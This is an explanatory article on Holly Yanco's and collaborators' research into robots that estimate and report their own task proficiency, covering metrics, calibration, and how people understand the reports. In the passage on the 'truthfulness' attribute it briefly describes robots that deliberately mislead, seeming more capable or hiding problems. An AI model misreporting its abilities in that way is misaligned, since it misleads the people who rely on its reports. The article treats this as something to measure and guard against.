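# Holly Yanco's research on robots that assess and report their own proficiency

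## The research programme and what it means by proficiency

Proficiency self-assessment is a robot's prediction, estimate or measurement of how well it can do a task. It matters because a person deciding whether to give a robot a job needs some idea of how the job will go. People routinely give their colleagues this information. Someone asked to mend a tap, for example, can say that they have never done it, or that they could manage with a bigger wrench. Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute holds that delegation within a team works when each member understands the objective, can estimate whether the task is feasible, and can give a reason for accepting or refusing it. People who supervise autonomous systems often know little beyond what the system reports to them, as Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich point out in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, so they have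 to guess how well a system will do if it cannot assess itself.

Holly Yanco is a Distinguished University Professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, where she directs the New England Robotics Validation and Experimentation (NERVE) Center, a robot test facility. Her field is human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together. In an interview with her university's news service (Aguirre (2018), *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense*), she complained that robots could not gauge how well they would do a task, offer to do a different part of it instead, or answer a question like "Why can't you do it?"

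### The SUCCESS project

A grant prompted that interview. The year before, the US Office of Naval Research had listed self-assessment as a topic for university teams in its *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*. The call defined proficiency as the performance an agent can achieve across the full range of conditions it may meet, including the environment, the context, the task and the agent's own state. Engineers already had methods for diagnosing known types of fault, but lacked methods for a working machine that meets conditions outside its experience or training data, such as a sound gripper facing a screw of a size it has never handled. The call also criticised methods that judge a learning system using only the information the system itself takes in, because such methods can inherit the system's weaknesses.

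The office wanted theory, metrics, computational models of how people assess themselves as they gain skill, and ways for machines to communicate their proficiency to people. It excluded methods for improving a machine's proficiency.

Four universities won the award in May 2018 with a project named SUCCESS, for Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success. The U.S. Department of Defense's official list of that year's awards, *FY2018 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2018), lists the Office of Naval Research as sponsor, Carnegie Mellon as the lead university and Aaron Steinfeld as principal investigator, with Brigham Young, Tufts and Lowell as partners. The grant was worth $7.5 million over five years. Lowell's share was $1.2 million, according to Aguirre, and Yanco led the work there.

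The announcement from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018), lists the rest of the team as Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon, Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich at Brigham Young, and Matthias Scheutz at Tufts. They planned to test robots on search tasks that need dexterity, such as reaching an arm around an obstacle to see a hidden item, or handling an object to find out what it contains. Yanco expected such tasks to scale up to urban search and rescue and to swarms of small drones mapping buildings. The teams would use a pair of Baxters, two-armed industrial robots with animated faces, and do much of the testing at Carnegie Mellon and the NERVE Center. Yanco also hoped to build a database of robots' self-assessments and proficiency.

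The work was divided roughly by university. Students at Carnegie Mellon worked on expressing a robot's confidence as an interval and on judging by sight whether a structure would stand. The Brigham Young group studied how well a robot's models and decision mechanisms fit the world it acts in. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022), from Tufts, describes how a robot can simulate a task before doing it to estimate how likely it is to succeed and where it would most probably fail. Lowell contributed testing and led the work on metrics. The main product of that work is a long review from all four universities, *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (July 2022), which collects measures for every step from the robot's estimate to the person's response. Adam Norton, of Lowell, is the first of its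 eleven authors and Yanco is the last.

Zhao Han, another of Yanco's collaborators, is not among the eleven. He worked with her on how robots explain their behaviour, and in 2020 they co-authored, with Scheutz and others, a demonstration of a robot adapting how it performed a task. The 2022 paper's running example resembles that demonstration's set-up.

### From the robot's report to the person's intent

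The researchers also organised two meetings to involve people from outside the grant. Steinfeld and Goodrich ran a workshop attached to the 2020 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. They had planned to hold it in Cambridge, England, on 23 March, but the pandemic turned it into a set of online talks. Steinfeld posted the *Proceedings of the 2020 Workshop on Assessing, Explaining, and Conveying Robot Proficiency* (2020) that May. As its title suggests, the workshop focused on how a robot should assess its proficiency and convey that assessment. One contribution was a proof of concept in which a Nao, a small humanoid robot, assessed itself before, during and after a task given to it by a person.

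Goodrich, Crandall, Steinfeld and Yanco organised a March 2022 symposium at Stanford, "Closing the Assessment Loop", in the spring series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In AAAI's *Call for Participation*, they still asked how a robot should convey its predicted ability on a new task and how it should report on a task it had just finished. They now also asked how a person can communicate intent to a robot, and how a robot should change its criteria for proficiency based on what the person wants. They said researchers had no agreed standards for any of this. The five papers that Goodrich, Crandall and colleagues (2022) list in *Proceedings of the AAAI SSS-22 Symposium on "Closing the Assessment Loop"* are similarly broad, ranging from a framework for self-assessment to shared control and a measure of how well teams of mixed skill work together.

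The organisers' working definition also changed. Self-assessment now meant evaluating how well a robot's capabilities and performance align with a person's intent in a given environment. Under the Navy's definition, a robot could in principle assess itself without considering anyone else, since it needed only an accurate idea of its own achievable performance. Under the newer definition, a robot can predict its own movements perfectly and still misjudge its proficiency. For example, it might quickly fill a bin with the right screws when the person wanted them sorted by length. The newer definition seems closer to what the person delegating the task cares about, but it is harder to apply because the robot has to infer the person's intent and may infer it wrongly.

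### Proficiency in four parts

Norton and colleagues settle on a definition that keeps the Navy's interest in varying conditions and leaves room for the person's standards. How proficient a given robot is at a task, with the sensors, actuators and computing power it has, depends on:

1. the probability that it will accomplish the task, and the extent to which it will;
2. the time limit, or the period over which it must keep performing;
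3. the set of variations in the environment;
4. the standards that apply in the context.

Their running example, the Fetch scenario, shows why it is not enough to say that a robot can do a task. A robot arm on a mobile base has to find bolts, screws and other components, put them into a particular type of bin, and deliver the bin to a station where a person builds gearboxes. It repeats this cycle to meet an hourly target for gearboxes. The person gave the robot the job, watches its progress, can ask questions or step in, and inspects each bin before building.

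A robot that always fills the bin but takes all morning is no use when there is an hourly target. One that manages under even lighting may fail in shadow. A bin that is one bolt short might do for a training exercise but stop a production line. The first item on the list also covers two quantities, the chance of filling the bin and how full the bin will be. A person who cannot close a gearbox without the last bolt would much rather have a 90% chance of a full bin than the certainty of one that is nine-tenths full, but a single score for "proficiency" would hide the difference.

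A robot can assess its own proficiency before, during or after a task. An assessment beforehand (*a priori* in the papers) is a prediction, which can help someone decide whether to give the robot the job. An assessment during the task (*in situ*) lets the robot or the person change course, for example by moving a bin that the robot keeps failing to grasp. An assessment afterwards (*post hoc*) is an evaluation that can inform the next attempt. The distinction goes back to the Navy, which asked for methods at all three times in its call and noted that a method has only estimates of the environment to use before the task but can use knowledge of the completed task afterwards.

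Norton and colleagues also describe increasingly sophisticated forms that the assessment can take. The simplest is an estimate of the probability or extent of success, perhaps with its uncertainty. Next is a set of measurements that correlate with proficiency, predict it or put bounds on it; in the Fetch scenario, the number of repeated attempts at picking up a screw would be one. The most sophisticated is an explanation of what led the robot to its assessment, such as a screw lying beyond the reach of its arm. Not every problem allows every form. The ranking makes sense as a measure of how much the person learns, but it is a poor guide to how hard each form is to produce. A robot can easily count its failed grasps, whereas a trustworthy probability of success on an unfamiliar task is hard to produce.

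Norton and colleagues argue that robots should be able to assess their own proficiency, given the necessary metrics, because some human experts can. These experts know what they can and cannot do and can often estimate their chances of success, though with some bias. The argument seems optimistic, because by the paper's own account human self-assessment relies on extensive experience of one's own behaviour, which a robot lacks when the task or setting is new.

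### Explanation, transparency and trust

Two older lines of research are closely related to this one, and the 2022 paper borrows metrics from both. One is explainable AI, which tries to tell people how a system works, what mistakes it can make, and why it acted as it did. It overlaps with self-assessment, but a robot can assess itself without explaining anything, for example by reporting a 30% chance of success and nothing more. An explanation may also set out the factors that limit an algorithm without indicating whether the algorithm will be useful in the case at hand. Explanations of why a system acted tend to come long after the decision to delegate. They are also meant for people, whereas a robot can act on its own assessment without anyone reading it, for example by switching to another goal.

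Norton and colleagues take their definition of transparency from earlier work by Chen and others, who define it as the quality of an interface that helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The definition focuses on what is happening during the task, and an interface can show a robot's beliefs and motives in detail without any measure of how well the robot is doing. Designers in this tradition work with three levels, starting with the agent's goals and actions, then adding its reasoning, then its projections of what will happen. Interfaces that include all three levels and show the uncertainty in them come closest to reporting proficiency.

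These reports are meant to help people trust a robot the right amount. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, a paper from the Stanford symposium, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) treat trust as a person's willingness to rely on the robot, which depends partly on how proficient the person believes it is. They warn that someone who trusts the robot too much may push it beyond its capabilities, while someone who trusts it too little may leave it idle when it could have helped. Trust calibration means bringing a person's trust into line with what the robot can do. A report can therefore be useful even when it lowers trust, for example by leading someone to stop relying on a robot that was about to drop things.

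Trust calibration differs from the calibration of the robot's own confidence, which measures whether tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. A partner's trust can be poorly calibrated even when the robot's estimates are excellent, because the partner may ignore them.

### The four-stage interaction flow

Norton and colleagues organise their metrics around several places where things can go wrong between the robot's estimate and the person's decision. In their four-stage flow, the robot assesses itself, it communicates the assessment, the person forms an understanding of it and shows that understanding in some way, and the robot perceives the person's response, including their intentions and values.

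In the middle of the Fetch scenario, the robot is about to lift a bin filled with screws. It assesses its proficiency at the lift, arrives at low confidence, and says, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." The person does not see why the confidence should be low, and asks. The robot then communicates its assessment again in more detail.

In that case the flow returns to communication, because the estimate is still valid and only the message needs to change. If the person physically changes the task to make success more likely, or suggests another strategy, the flow goes back further, because the old estimate is out of date and the robot has to assess itself again. Some interactions skip a stage. For example, a robot that cannot perceive the person's response cannot carry out the last stage, so it cannot tell whether the person understood its warning.

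Each stage depends on the one before it, so reporting a bad initial estimate clearly does not correct it. The person may understand the estimate fully and still base a plan on false information.

The framework assumes that the robot reports to what Norton and colleagues call a "problem holder", a person who asked for the task, has some experience with the robot, and uses its reports to decide what to do or to change the robot's goals. They describe one person and one robot for simplicity, and intend the metrics to carry over to larger teams. They leave out bystanders and robots in social roles, so the framework doesn't cover someone walking past the robot in a corridor, who might also want to know how well it steers.

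## How a robot estimates its own proficiency, and how to check the estimate

Norton and colleagues list thirteen metrics for the stage at which a robot assesses itself, grouped into uncertainty, performance, time and events. The robot can use some of them to make an estimate, such as a running count of its failed grasps. Others are mainly useful for checking an estimate once the outcome is known. Norton and colleagues call the collection a starting point because researchers have yet to validate some of the metrics thoroughly in experiments.

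### Uncertainty, performance, time and events

Uncertainty concerns how sure the robot is that it can do a task to a given standard, which differs from a prediction of failure. A robot whose arm is too short to reach a screw can be almost certain that it will fail. A robot facing an unfamiliar type of screw is uncertain if it comes up with several grasps, one of which might work, but can't tell the good ones from the bad. The first robot should turn the job down or ask someone to move the screw, while the second would gain more from a demonstration.

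One uncertainty metric checks a robot's uncertainty against its results by correlating the spread of its model's outputs with how well it then performs. Another measures how accurately the robot picks the training examples that would make it less uncertain, assuming a teacher is available to label them. A third, called risk-averse reward, adds up a score over many decisions, with separate values for being right, being wrong and declining to act. Robots mostly use these metrics during a task, but can also use them before and after it.

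Performance metrics mostly apply during and after a task, but a robot can also predict its performance from its record on earlier tasks if it can judge how similar the new task is. Mission progress is the share of sub-tasks completed, and the rate of replanning shows how often the robot had to abandon its plan. The accuracy-rejection curve shows how the success rate on accepted tasks changes as the robot declines more tasks. Poor performance does not prove poor proficiency, since the cause may be outside the robot's control.

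Time metrics apply before, during and after a task. Before starting, the robot can compare its predicted completion time with the time limit, and afterwards it can compare the prediction with the actual time. Productive time is how long the robot works without help. Reliability is how long it keeps meeting the required standard, often expressed as the mean time between failures. Forecasting time is the interval between the prediction of a failure and the failure itself. It deserves particular attention because a correct warning is of little use to someone who has no time to act on it.

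The easiest measures to record are counts of events, such as interventions, repeated attempts, and the times the robot's performance goes outside acceptable bounds. These counts are useful during and after a task, though the robot can also use its success rate over past repetitions to adjust its confidence before the next one. The counts depend heavily on the robot's settings. A robot that must ask for help after two failed grasps will log more interventions than an identical robot that may try ten times, so a fair comparison must give both robots the same limit.

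### Ten invented tasks

An example with invented figures shows how a few of these metrics work. A robot states its confidence in each of ten tasks, and then attempts them all.

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The robot succeeds at six of the ten tasks, or 60%. If it had declined the three tasks with the lowest confidence, it would have succeeded at five of the remaining seven, or 71%. If it had declined the lowest six, it would have succeeded at all four that were left, but it would have turned down two tasks that it could have done. These results are three points on its accuracy-rejection curve.

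How many tasks a robot should decline depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 5 and declining scores 0. With a chance *p* of success, an attempt earns *p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A robot that attempts only tasks above that threshold attempts the first three and scores +3, while one that attempts everything scores −14. The first robot also declines the task at 0.8, which would have succeeded, but an attempt at those odds loses 0.2 points on average.

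The rule works only if the confidences are well calibrated. Here they roughly are, averaging 62% while the robot succeeds 60% of the time. Discrimination is a separate property. One way to measure it is to pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. That happens in 20 of the 24 pairs, a score of 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Halving all the confidences would not change their order or the discrimination score, but no task would reach 5/6, so the robot would never do anything.

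### A robot that answers questions about its chances

The simplest way to give a robot a success probability is to store one with each action, as the Tufts group did with the Nao robot mentioned earlier. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group extended DIARC, a software architecture that lets robots converse in ordinary language and inspect their own goals and actions. Each action has a script listing its steps, the conditions that must hold before and during it, the expected result, and a probability of success. If the robot has no probability for a whole action, it multiplies the probabilities of the action's steps.

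In the demonstration, a person asked the Nao whether it could dance. It said that it could, listed seven movements of its arms and head, and gave its probability of success as 0.9, which the researchers had supplied. The person then told it to dance, paused it partway, and asked for the current, previous and next steps, and it gave all three. After the dance, it gave its probability of success as 0.91667. Frasca and colleagues do not give the formula, but treating the original 0.9 as the record of five earlier attempts and adding one success produces the new figure.

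The robot assigns a success probability of 0.5 to any basic movement it has never tried, so someone hearing "0.5" could not tell whether it had failed half its attempts or had made none. If all seven steps of the dance were new, multiplying their probabilities would give a figure below 1%, which seems far too low for a few arm and head movements. The robot also kept one probability per action whatever the surroundings, so picking up an object would get the same figure on a cluttered table as on a clear one. Partway through a task, it still calculated the chance of completing the whole action, including steps it had already finished. Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on stored probabilities and ignore the surroundings, and suggest that the robot could simulate an unfamiliar action repeatedly to get a better estimate.

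A demonstration like this can show that the parts work together. The robot interpreted the questions, found the right step in its records and updated a number from experience. One dance is almost no evidence of whether 0.9 was accurate, since a robot that fell in half its dances would have had a 50% chance of finishing this one. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.9 from one of 0.917 would take roughly a thousand dances.

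Frasca, Han and colleagues (2020) presented *Going Cognitive*, the demonstration that Yanco and Han co-authored, at the IROS robotics conference. They compared a program custom-built for the task with a general-purpose architecture that could learn and modify the task from instructions in ordinary language, and found no significant difference in overall performance. This comparison is better evidence than a single successful run, but it concerns flexibility and does not show that a robot can predict its own results.

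### Checking the assumptions behind the program

The Brigham Young group wanted estimates that responded to a robot's working conditions. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that every robot program relies on assumptions. A navigation program may assume that the camera image is clear, that obstacles stay where they are and that the wheels drive straight. The robot should perform about as well as its planner predicts when its program's assumptions hold, and probably worse when they don't. Experience can show how much worse.

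The method has four steps:

1. The designer lists the assumptions and writes a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each one while the robot works. The designer adds a few progress checkers, which measure things like average speed or the share of the job done.
2. The robot runs the task many times under good and bad conditions. At each moment it records the checkers' readings, and afterwards it works out how much longer the rest of the job took than the planner had expected.
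3. On a new run, the robot finds the past moments whose readings most resemble the present ones. It multiplies the planner's estimate of the time remaining by the slowdown seen in each of those cases, and adds the time already spent.
4. Each past case now predicts a finishing time. The robot gives more weight to the closer matches, and its probability of success is the share of the weight belonging to cases that finish within the limit.

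One test robot was an arm that had 300 seconds to rearrange blocks and took about nine seconds per move. In a hypothetical run, the arm has used 60 seconds and has 12 moves left, which the planner expects to take another 108 seconds. Scaling that estimate by a past case that took twice as long as planned gives a finish at 276 seconds, within the limit. A past case that took two and a half times as long as planned gives 330 seconds, which is a failure. If the cases that give a finish within the limit carry 70% of the total weight, the robot estimates its chance of success at 70%.

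Cao and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, a simulated robot had to reach its charger while the researchers blurred or distorted its camera image, slowed its wheels or made it drift. They trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on two others, with 41 runs in each. The second task was a simpler grid maze in which the robot's moves sometimes went astray and it could have wrong beliefs about the maze. They trained the predictor on runs with at most one wrong belief and tested it on runs with two. In the third task, a real Sawyer arm had to arrange nine coloured blocks. There were 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered the camera settings in two-thirds of each set.

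In the charger task, runs with more violated assumptions per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 across the four mazes. This supports the method's premise but does not measure prediction error. On all three tasks, the predictor separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. It reached that point much sooner in the charger and block tasks, where an overhead camera showed the whole scene, than in the grid maze, where the robot could sense only its immediate surroundings.

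Alignment checkers gave earlier warnings than progress checkers. When the researchers added noise to the camera image a minute into a run that had been going well, the alignment checkers' estimate fell at once. The progress checkers' estimate stayed high for a long time because the robot's good start still raised it.

Two other trials went worse. In one, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for detecting scene changes did not work properly, and the training data contained nothing similar, so the alignment checkers kept predicting success. The progress checkers detected that the arm was making no progress, and the combined estimate fell after 30 to 40 seconds. In the other trial, the researchers damaged a simulated robot's wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but the robot had never experienced such severe drift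 and kept predicting that it would arrive in time.

The robot lacked a working check for the cause of the trouble with the blocks, while with the wheel it had the check but no relevant experience from which to judge the consequences. Adding checkers would help only with the first fault, and they take a lot of work to build. The charger robot's decision-making programs took about 1,100 lines of code, and its self-assessment took over 2,700. Some of that effort may be unnecessary, since the camera checkers alone did nearly as well as the full set in that task. But the designers could know that only after building the rest, and another robot might need a different selection.

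### A second model to judge the first

The 2023 study measured discrimination but not calibration. A follow-up from the same group measured both. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, also added a second model. The original model forecasts success or failure, and the new one estimates the chance that this forecast is right, using four features:

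- how far the present readings are from the nearest past cases
- how confident the original model is in its forecast
- how much of the predicted total time the robot has already used
- how much of the task it has completed

The distance feature addresses problems like the one the damaged wheel exposed, because the forecast is less trustworthy when readings are unlike any past case. The two measures of progress matter because less can still go wrong near the end of a job.

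Cao and colleagues compared the new model with Platt calibration and isotonic regression, two standard methods for adjusting a model's probabilities to fit observed results. To measure calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. For the second model, a success means a correct forecast.

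| Model | What it predicts | Charger: discrimination | Charger: calibration error | Blocks: discrimination | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Task success | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Original, more training data | Task success | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Original, Platt calibration | Task success | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Original, isotonic regression | Task success | 0.918 | 1.3% | 0.774 | 3.1% |
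| Second model | Whether the original forecast is right | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

On the real arm, the original model's probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average, which would badly mislead anyone using a rule like the 5/6 threshold. Platt calibration cut the error to under 2 points. It left discrimination unchanged because, like halving the confidences in the ten-task example, it changes the probabilities but keeps their order.

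Cao and colleagues present the second model as improving both calibration and discrimination. The calibration gain is real, though no larger than the standard corrections achieved. The rise in discrimination on the blocks from 0.774 to 0.948 is harder to interpret, because the first score measures how well the original model separates successful runs from failed ones, while the second measures how well the new model separates right forecasts from wrong ones. A fairer test would convert the new model's output back into a chance of task success, so that a forecast of failure with a 90% chance of being right becomes a 10% chance of success. Cao and colleagues leave how to combine the models to future work. On the charger task, giving the original model more data produced the highest discrimination of all.

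The test on the arm also provides less evidence than its 5,612 samples suggest. The samples are moments within runs, and those from the same run share an outcome and often look alike. The earlier study that supplied the data had only about sixty runs in its main training and test sets. The arm's data covered just two conditions, normal operation and a faulty camera, so the test could not show whether the second model would have detected a problem when someone started moving the blocks. The method needs extra training data and a measure of task progress, which may be hard to define for a complicated job.

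### Confidence in learned robot policies

Many newer robots are controlled by a single neural network instead of a separate mapper, planner and controller whose assumptions a designer could list. A vision-language-action model is one such network, which learns from examples to turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Its designers cannot write a checker for each assumption because they do not know what the network relies on. Any estimate of proficiency has to come from the network's outputs, from its internal activity or from watching the robot.

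Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimated a model's confidence from its outputs. They found that better task performance did not come with worse calibration. Rewording an instruction several times and averaging the model's confidence across the versions improved calibration. The model's confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress on the task. This fits the results from Brigham Young, but it makes the estimate less useful to a person who has to decide beforehand whether to give the robot the job.

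In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that learns from successful and failed runs to turn a network's internal features into a single score for the likelihood of failure. They tested it with three vision-language-action models, in simulation and on real robots, and included tasks absent from the detector's training. This test was harder than the one the block-arranging arm faced, and more relevant to robots that are supposed to follow new instructions.

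Hand-written checkers were weak because their designers had to foresee every cause of failure. Learning removes that need, and a learned detector might pick up signs of trouble that no designer thought to list. But it relies more heavily on experience, so the problem with the damaged wheel remains. In a setting unlike its training, the robot may report high confidence because nothing it has learned connects what it sees with failure. A new task in a familiar room tests only part of this, since the lighting, the objects or the robot's own hardware can also change. A designer who discovers a missing assumption can write one more checker, but correcting misplaced learned confidence usually takes examples from the setting where it went wrong, including examples of the robot failing there.

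## How a robot reports its proficiency, and how to check that people understand

A robot that estimates it has, say, a 30% chance of lifting a bin must report this in a way that a person will notice and can use. The channel limits what the robot can convey. Norton and colleagues favour speech for short messages that need an immediate response, and a screen for messages that are complex, concern a location or will need checking again later.

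### Speech, screens, lights and movement

Text on a screen appears all at once, but the person has to stop and read it. Charts and heat maps can show more information but are harder to interpret. Lights on the robot's body work for alerts and simple facts, such as which way it is about to turn. Movement and projection can refer directly to things in the room. A robot can point at a screw or move its arm to show that it cannot lift something, and a projector can draw the robot's planned path on the floor. Robots can also combine channels. People are more likely to receive a message given in both speech and text. A robot can convey more at once by splitting the content, for example by showing a low battery level on the screen while saying its chance of success aloud.

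In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (2021), Han, Phillips and Yanco tested how far a robot's movement can replace words. Participants watched an online video of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a cup, but the researchers did not tell them that the cup was slightly out of reach. In the six versions of the video, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it, each with or without a headshake. Participants thought the robot should explain itself whichever version they saw. They took the headshake for disobedience and could not tell what the arm movement was for.

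Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, sorted the reasons people gave in a sample of 372. The most common reason, given by 98 people, was that the failure was not what they had expected. Another 82 wanted to confirm that the robot would do the task, would do it correctly or was capable of it, which is very close to asking the robot to report its proficiency. Forty-three wanted to get the robot fixed, and 21 wanted to correct their own part in the request.

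Asking people whether a robot should explain itself is a lenient test, because an explanation has no downside for someone who is only watching a video. Viewers' misreadings of the head and arm movements are stronger evidence, because the researchers had designed those movements to hint that the cup was out of reach. Norton and colleagues cite a study by Kwon and others in which repeating an expressive movement made it clearer why a robot could not do a task. The two results are compatible, since one movement can be clearer than another and still leave people wanting an explanation in words.

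Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) partly replicated this work in person in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, in which 24 people watched a robot fail at moving blocks. The robot looked at the block, and in some versions it also moved its arm, projected an image or spoke. Participants preferred speech as the most human-like form of explanation, and projection did about as well as the other non-verbal cues. The results were consistent with an earlier online study, which gives some support for using videos in this research.

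Speech works less well when the robot does not know what went wrong. *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in which Han and Yanco studied this problem. A mobile robot had picked up an object it had misidentified, detoured around something on the floor, and put the object in the wrong compartment of a caddy. By the time the robot came to explain, the scene had changed. It could not give the causes because it did not know that its vision had failed.

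Instead, the robot gave people clues to help them infer the causes, using speech, projected markers, a physical replay of its actions or a combination. With its gripper over the place where it had grasped the object, it said, "Ok. I picked up a gearbox bottom from here." Even if the robot had misidentified the object, this could still show people where it had picked it up. The "Ok" was meant to get the listener's attention, because the cup experiment had found that people like a robot to address them before it explains. Replay with both speech and projection helped people most. Of the single cues, speech was best for showing where the robot had put the object, and projected arrows were best for showing what the surroundings had been like.

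### What a report can contain

*Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Allspaw and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a summary, which briefly recounts what a robot did, from an explanation, which gives insight into why. The planned system had one component to summarise the robot's states, one to store and search them, and one to communicate with the person. A robot can answer questions about an earlier failure only if it has kept a record of it.

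Norton and colleagues break reports down further into ten attributes. The first six in the table concern the report's content, and the other four concern how the robot presents it.

| Attribute | What it covers | Example from the Fetch scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Other ways to do the task | The red bin is closer than the green one, so the bolts are more likely to end up in it |
| Contextual reference | Things in the scene that affect the robot's chances | The table on the left is blocking the arm |
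| Governance | Rules the robot has to follow | The robot may not leave its area, so it cannot fetch a dropped screw |
| Impact | Effects on the rest of the task | A dropped bolt would make the whole job less likely to succeed, because the robot is bad at picking things up off the floor |
| Novelty | How familiar the task is | The robot has never handled screws of this size |
| Probability | The chance of success, in words or figures | There is a 25% chance of getting the screws into the bin |
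| Framing | Whether the report is about success or failure, and of what kind | The gripper cannot open wide enough for the bin |
| Truthfulness | Whether the report is honest | The robot reports no problems when it has some minor ones |
| Redundancy | Whether two channels carry the same content | The robot mentions a screw and tilts its head towards it |
| Scope | How much of the task the report covers | The robot missed the time limit, which is one requirement among several |

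Framing includes whether the robot tried and failed, cannot try because of something nobody can change, or could try if somebody changed something. This distinction matters to anyone deciding what to do next, because rearranging the table makes sense only in the last case.

Truthfulness is on the list because a robot may mislead people on purpose, such as by seeming more capable than it is or by giving them a false sense of control. The example in the table is mild because the hidden problems are unlikely to affect the work, but the same reassurance would also hide a serious fault that the robot had wrongly judged to be minor. To score truthfulness, an evaluator has to compare the robot's message with the robot's own estimate.

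The attributes lead to two simple measures. Communicability compares the number of attributes a robot is able to express with the full list. Comprehensiveness is the number in a particular message divided by the number the robot can express. Suppose a robot can express the six kinds of content and nothing else on the list, so that its communicability is 6/10. It says:

> I have a 25% chance of gripping this screw, because I have never handled one this size.

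The message contains a probability, a contextual reference and a comment on novelty, which are three of the six attributes the robot can express, so its comprehensiveness is 3/6. The same message from a robot that could express only those three would score 3/3. The ratio measures how much of what a robot can express is included in its message, so it is a poor way to compare what people learn from two different robots. Counting the attributes, three in both cases, is fairer for that purpose.

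The first robot could raise its score to 6/6 by adding:

> The smaller screws in the red bin would be easier. If I drop it, I'm not allowed to leave my area to fetch it, so the bin will be one short.

The message has grown from 17 words to 48. At 150 words a minute, it takes about 19 seconds to say instead of 7. Forty such reports an hour would take nearly 13 minutes instead of under 5, not counting the time the robot needs to compose them and the person needs to absorb them. Norton and colleagues measure these times separately, and suggest gauging mental effort with workload questionnaires or by giving the person a second task at the same time. They also propose measures of clutter, such as the proportion of words in a message that are not repeats.

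A longer report is worth the time only if the person can use the extra content. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* found that people preferred brevity. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), from another group, found a similar preference in scenarios where a robot helped to clean a kitchen. People wanted short explanations that gave the intention behind a confusing action and the relevant circumstances. Their desire for an explanation increased with how much the action surprised them. This fits the reasons people gave in the cup experiment, and suggests that a robot might save its longer reports for when it is about to do something unexpected.

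Counting attributes is partly a matter of opinion. A strict coder could argue that any sentence about a task has a scope and a framing, which would change both scores above. Norton and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that several people code each message and check their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Han and Yanco used the same check on the reasons in the cup experiment. A second person coded a tenth of the answers, and kappa reached 0.84 after they merged similar categories.

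### Three levels of understanding

Norton and colleagues divide a person's understanding into perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose the robot says, "I am unlikely to succeed at retrieving the large screw." Perception means hearing the words. A noisy workshop might drown out everything after "succeed". An evaluator can test perception by asking the listener to repeat the message, as pilots do with air traffic controllers, and counting the errors. The evaluator can also count how often the listener asks questions such as "Did you say 'small' or 'large'?"

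Comprehension means getting the right meaning from the words. Someone who knows only about the small screws may hear the sentence perfectly and still think it refers to those. Read-back would not reveal the mistake, because the person could repeat every word. Evaluators can look for nods or count questions about meaning, such as "Is this the type of screw that caused the trouble?" But most measures at this level are people's own ratings of how clear, coherent or informative a message was.

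Projection means using the message to plan. An evaluator can pause the task and ask the person what the robot will do next. Researchers did this with people operating several simulated drones, who had to say which way each would go. Watching what the person does is less disruptive. They may change the command, for example by telling the robot to deliver empty bins while they gather the screws themselves, or change the surroundings by moving something out of the way. To interpret these actions, the evaluator has to make an assumption about the person's reasoning, and the measurement will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

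In a case from the 2022 paper, projection fails although perception and comprehension succeed. A person hears that the robot is unlikely to pick up a screw and turns the screw upright to help, but the screw is too big for the gripper. The person needed to know why the estimate was low. An evaluator who only counted the changes the person made to the surroundings might conclude that the warning had worked, since the person responded sensibly to what they knew. The person might also have felt sure that turning the screw would help, which is why Norton and colleagues measure how easily someone makes a prediction separately from whether it is right.

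People don't always need to understand a robot's limits fully to work around them. Someone who hears the warning can fetch the screw themselves, even if they don't know how wide the gripper opens.

### Explaining a failure before or after it happens

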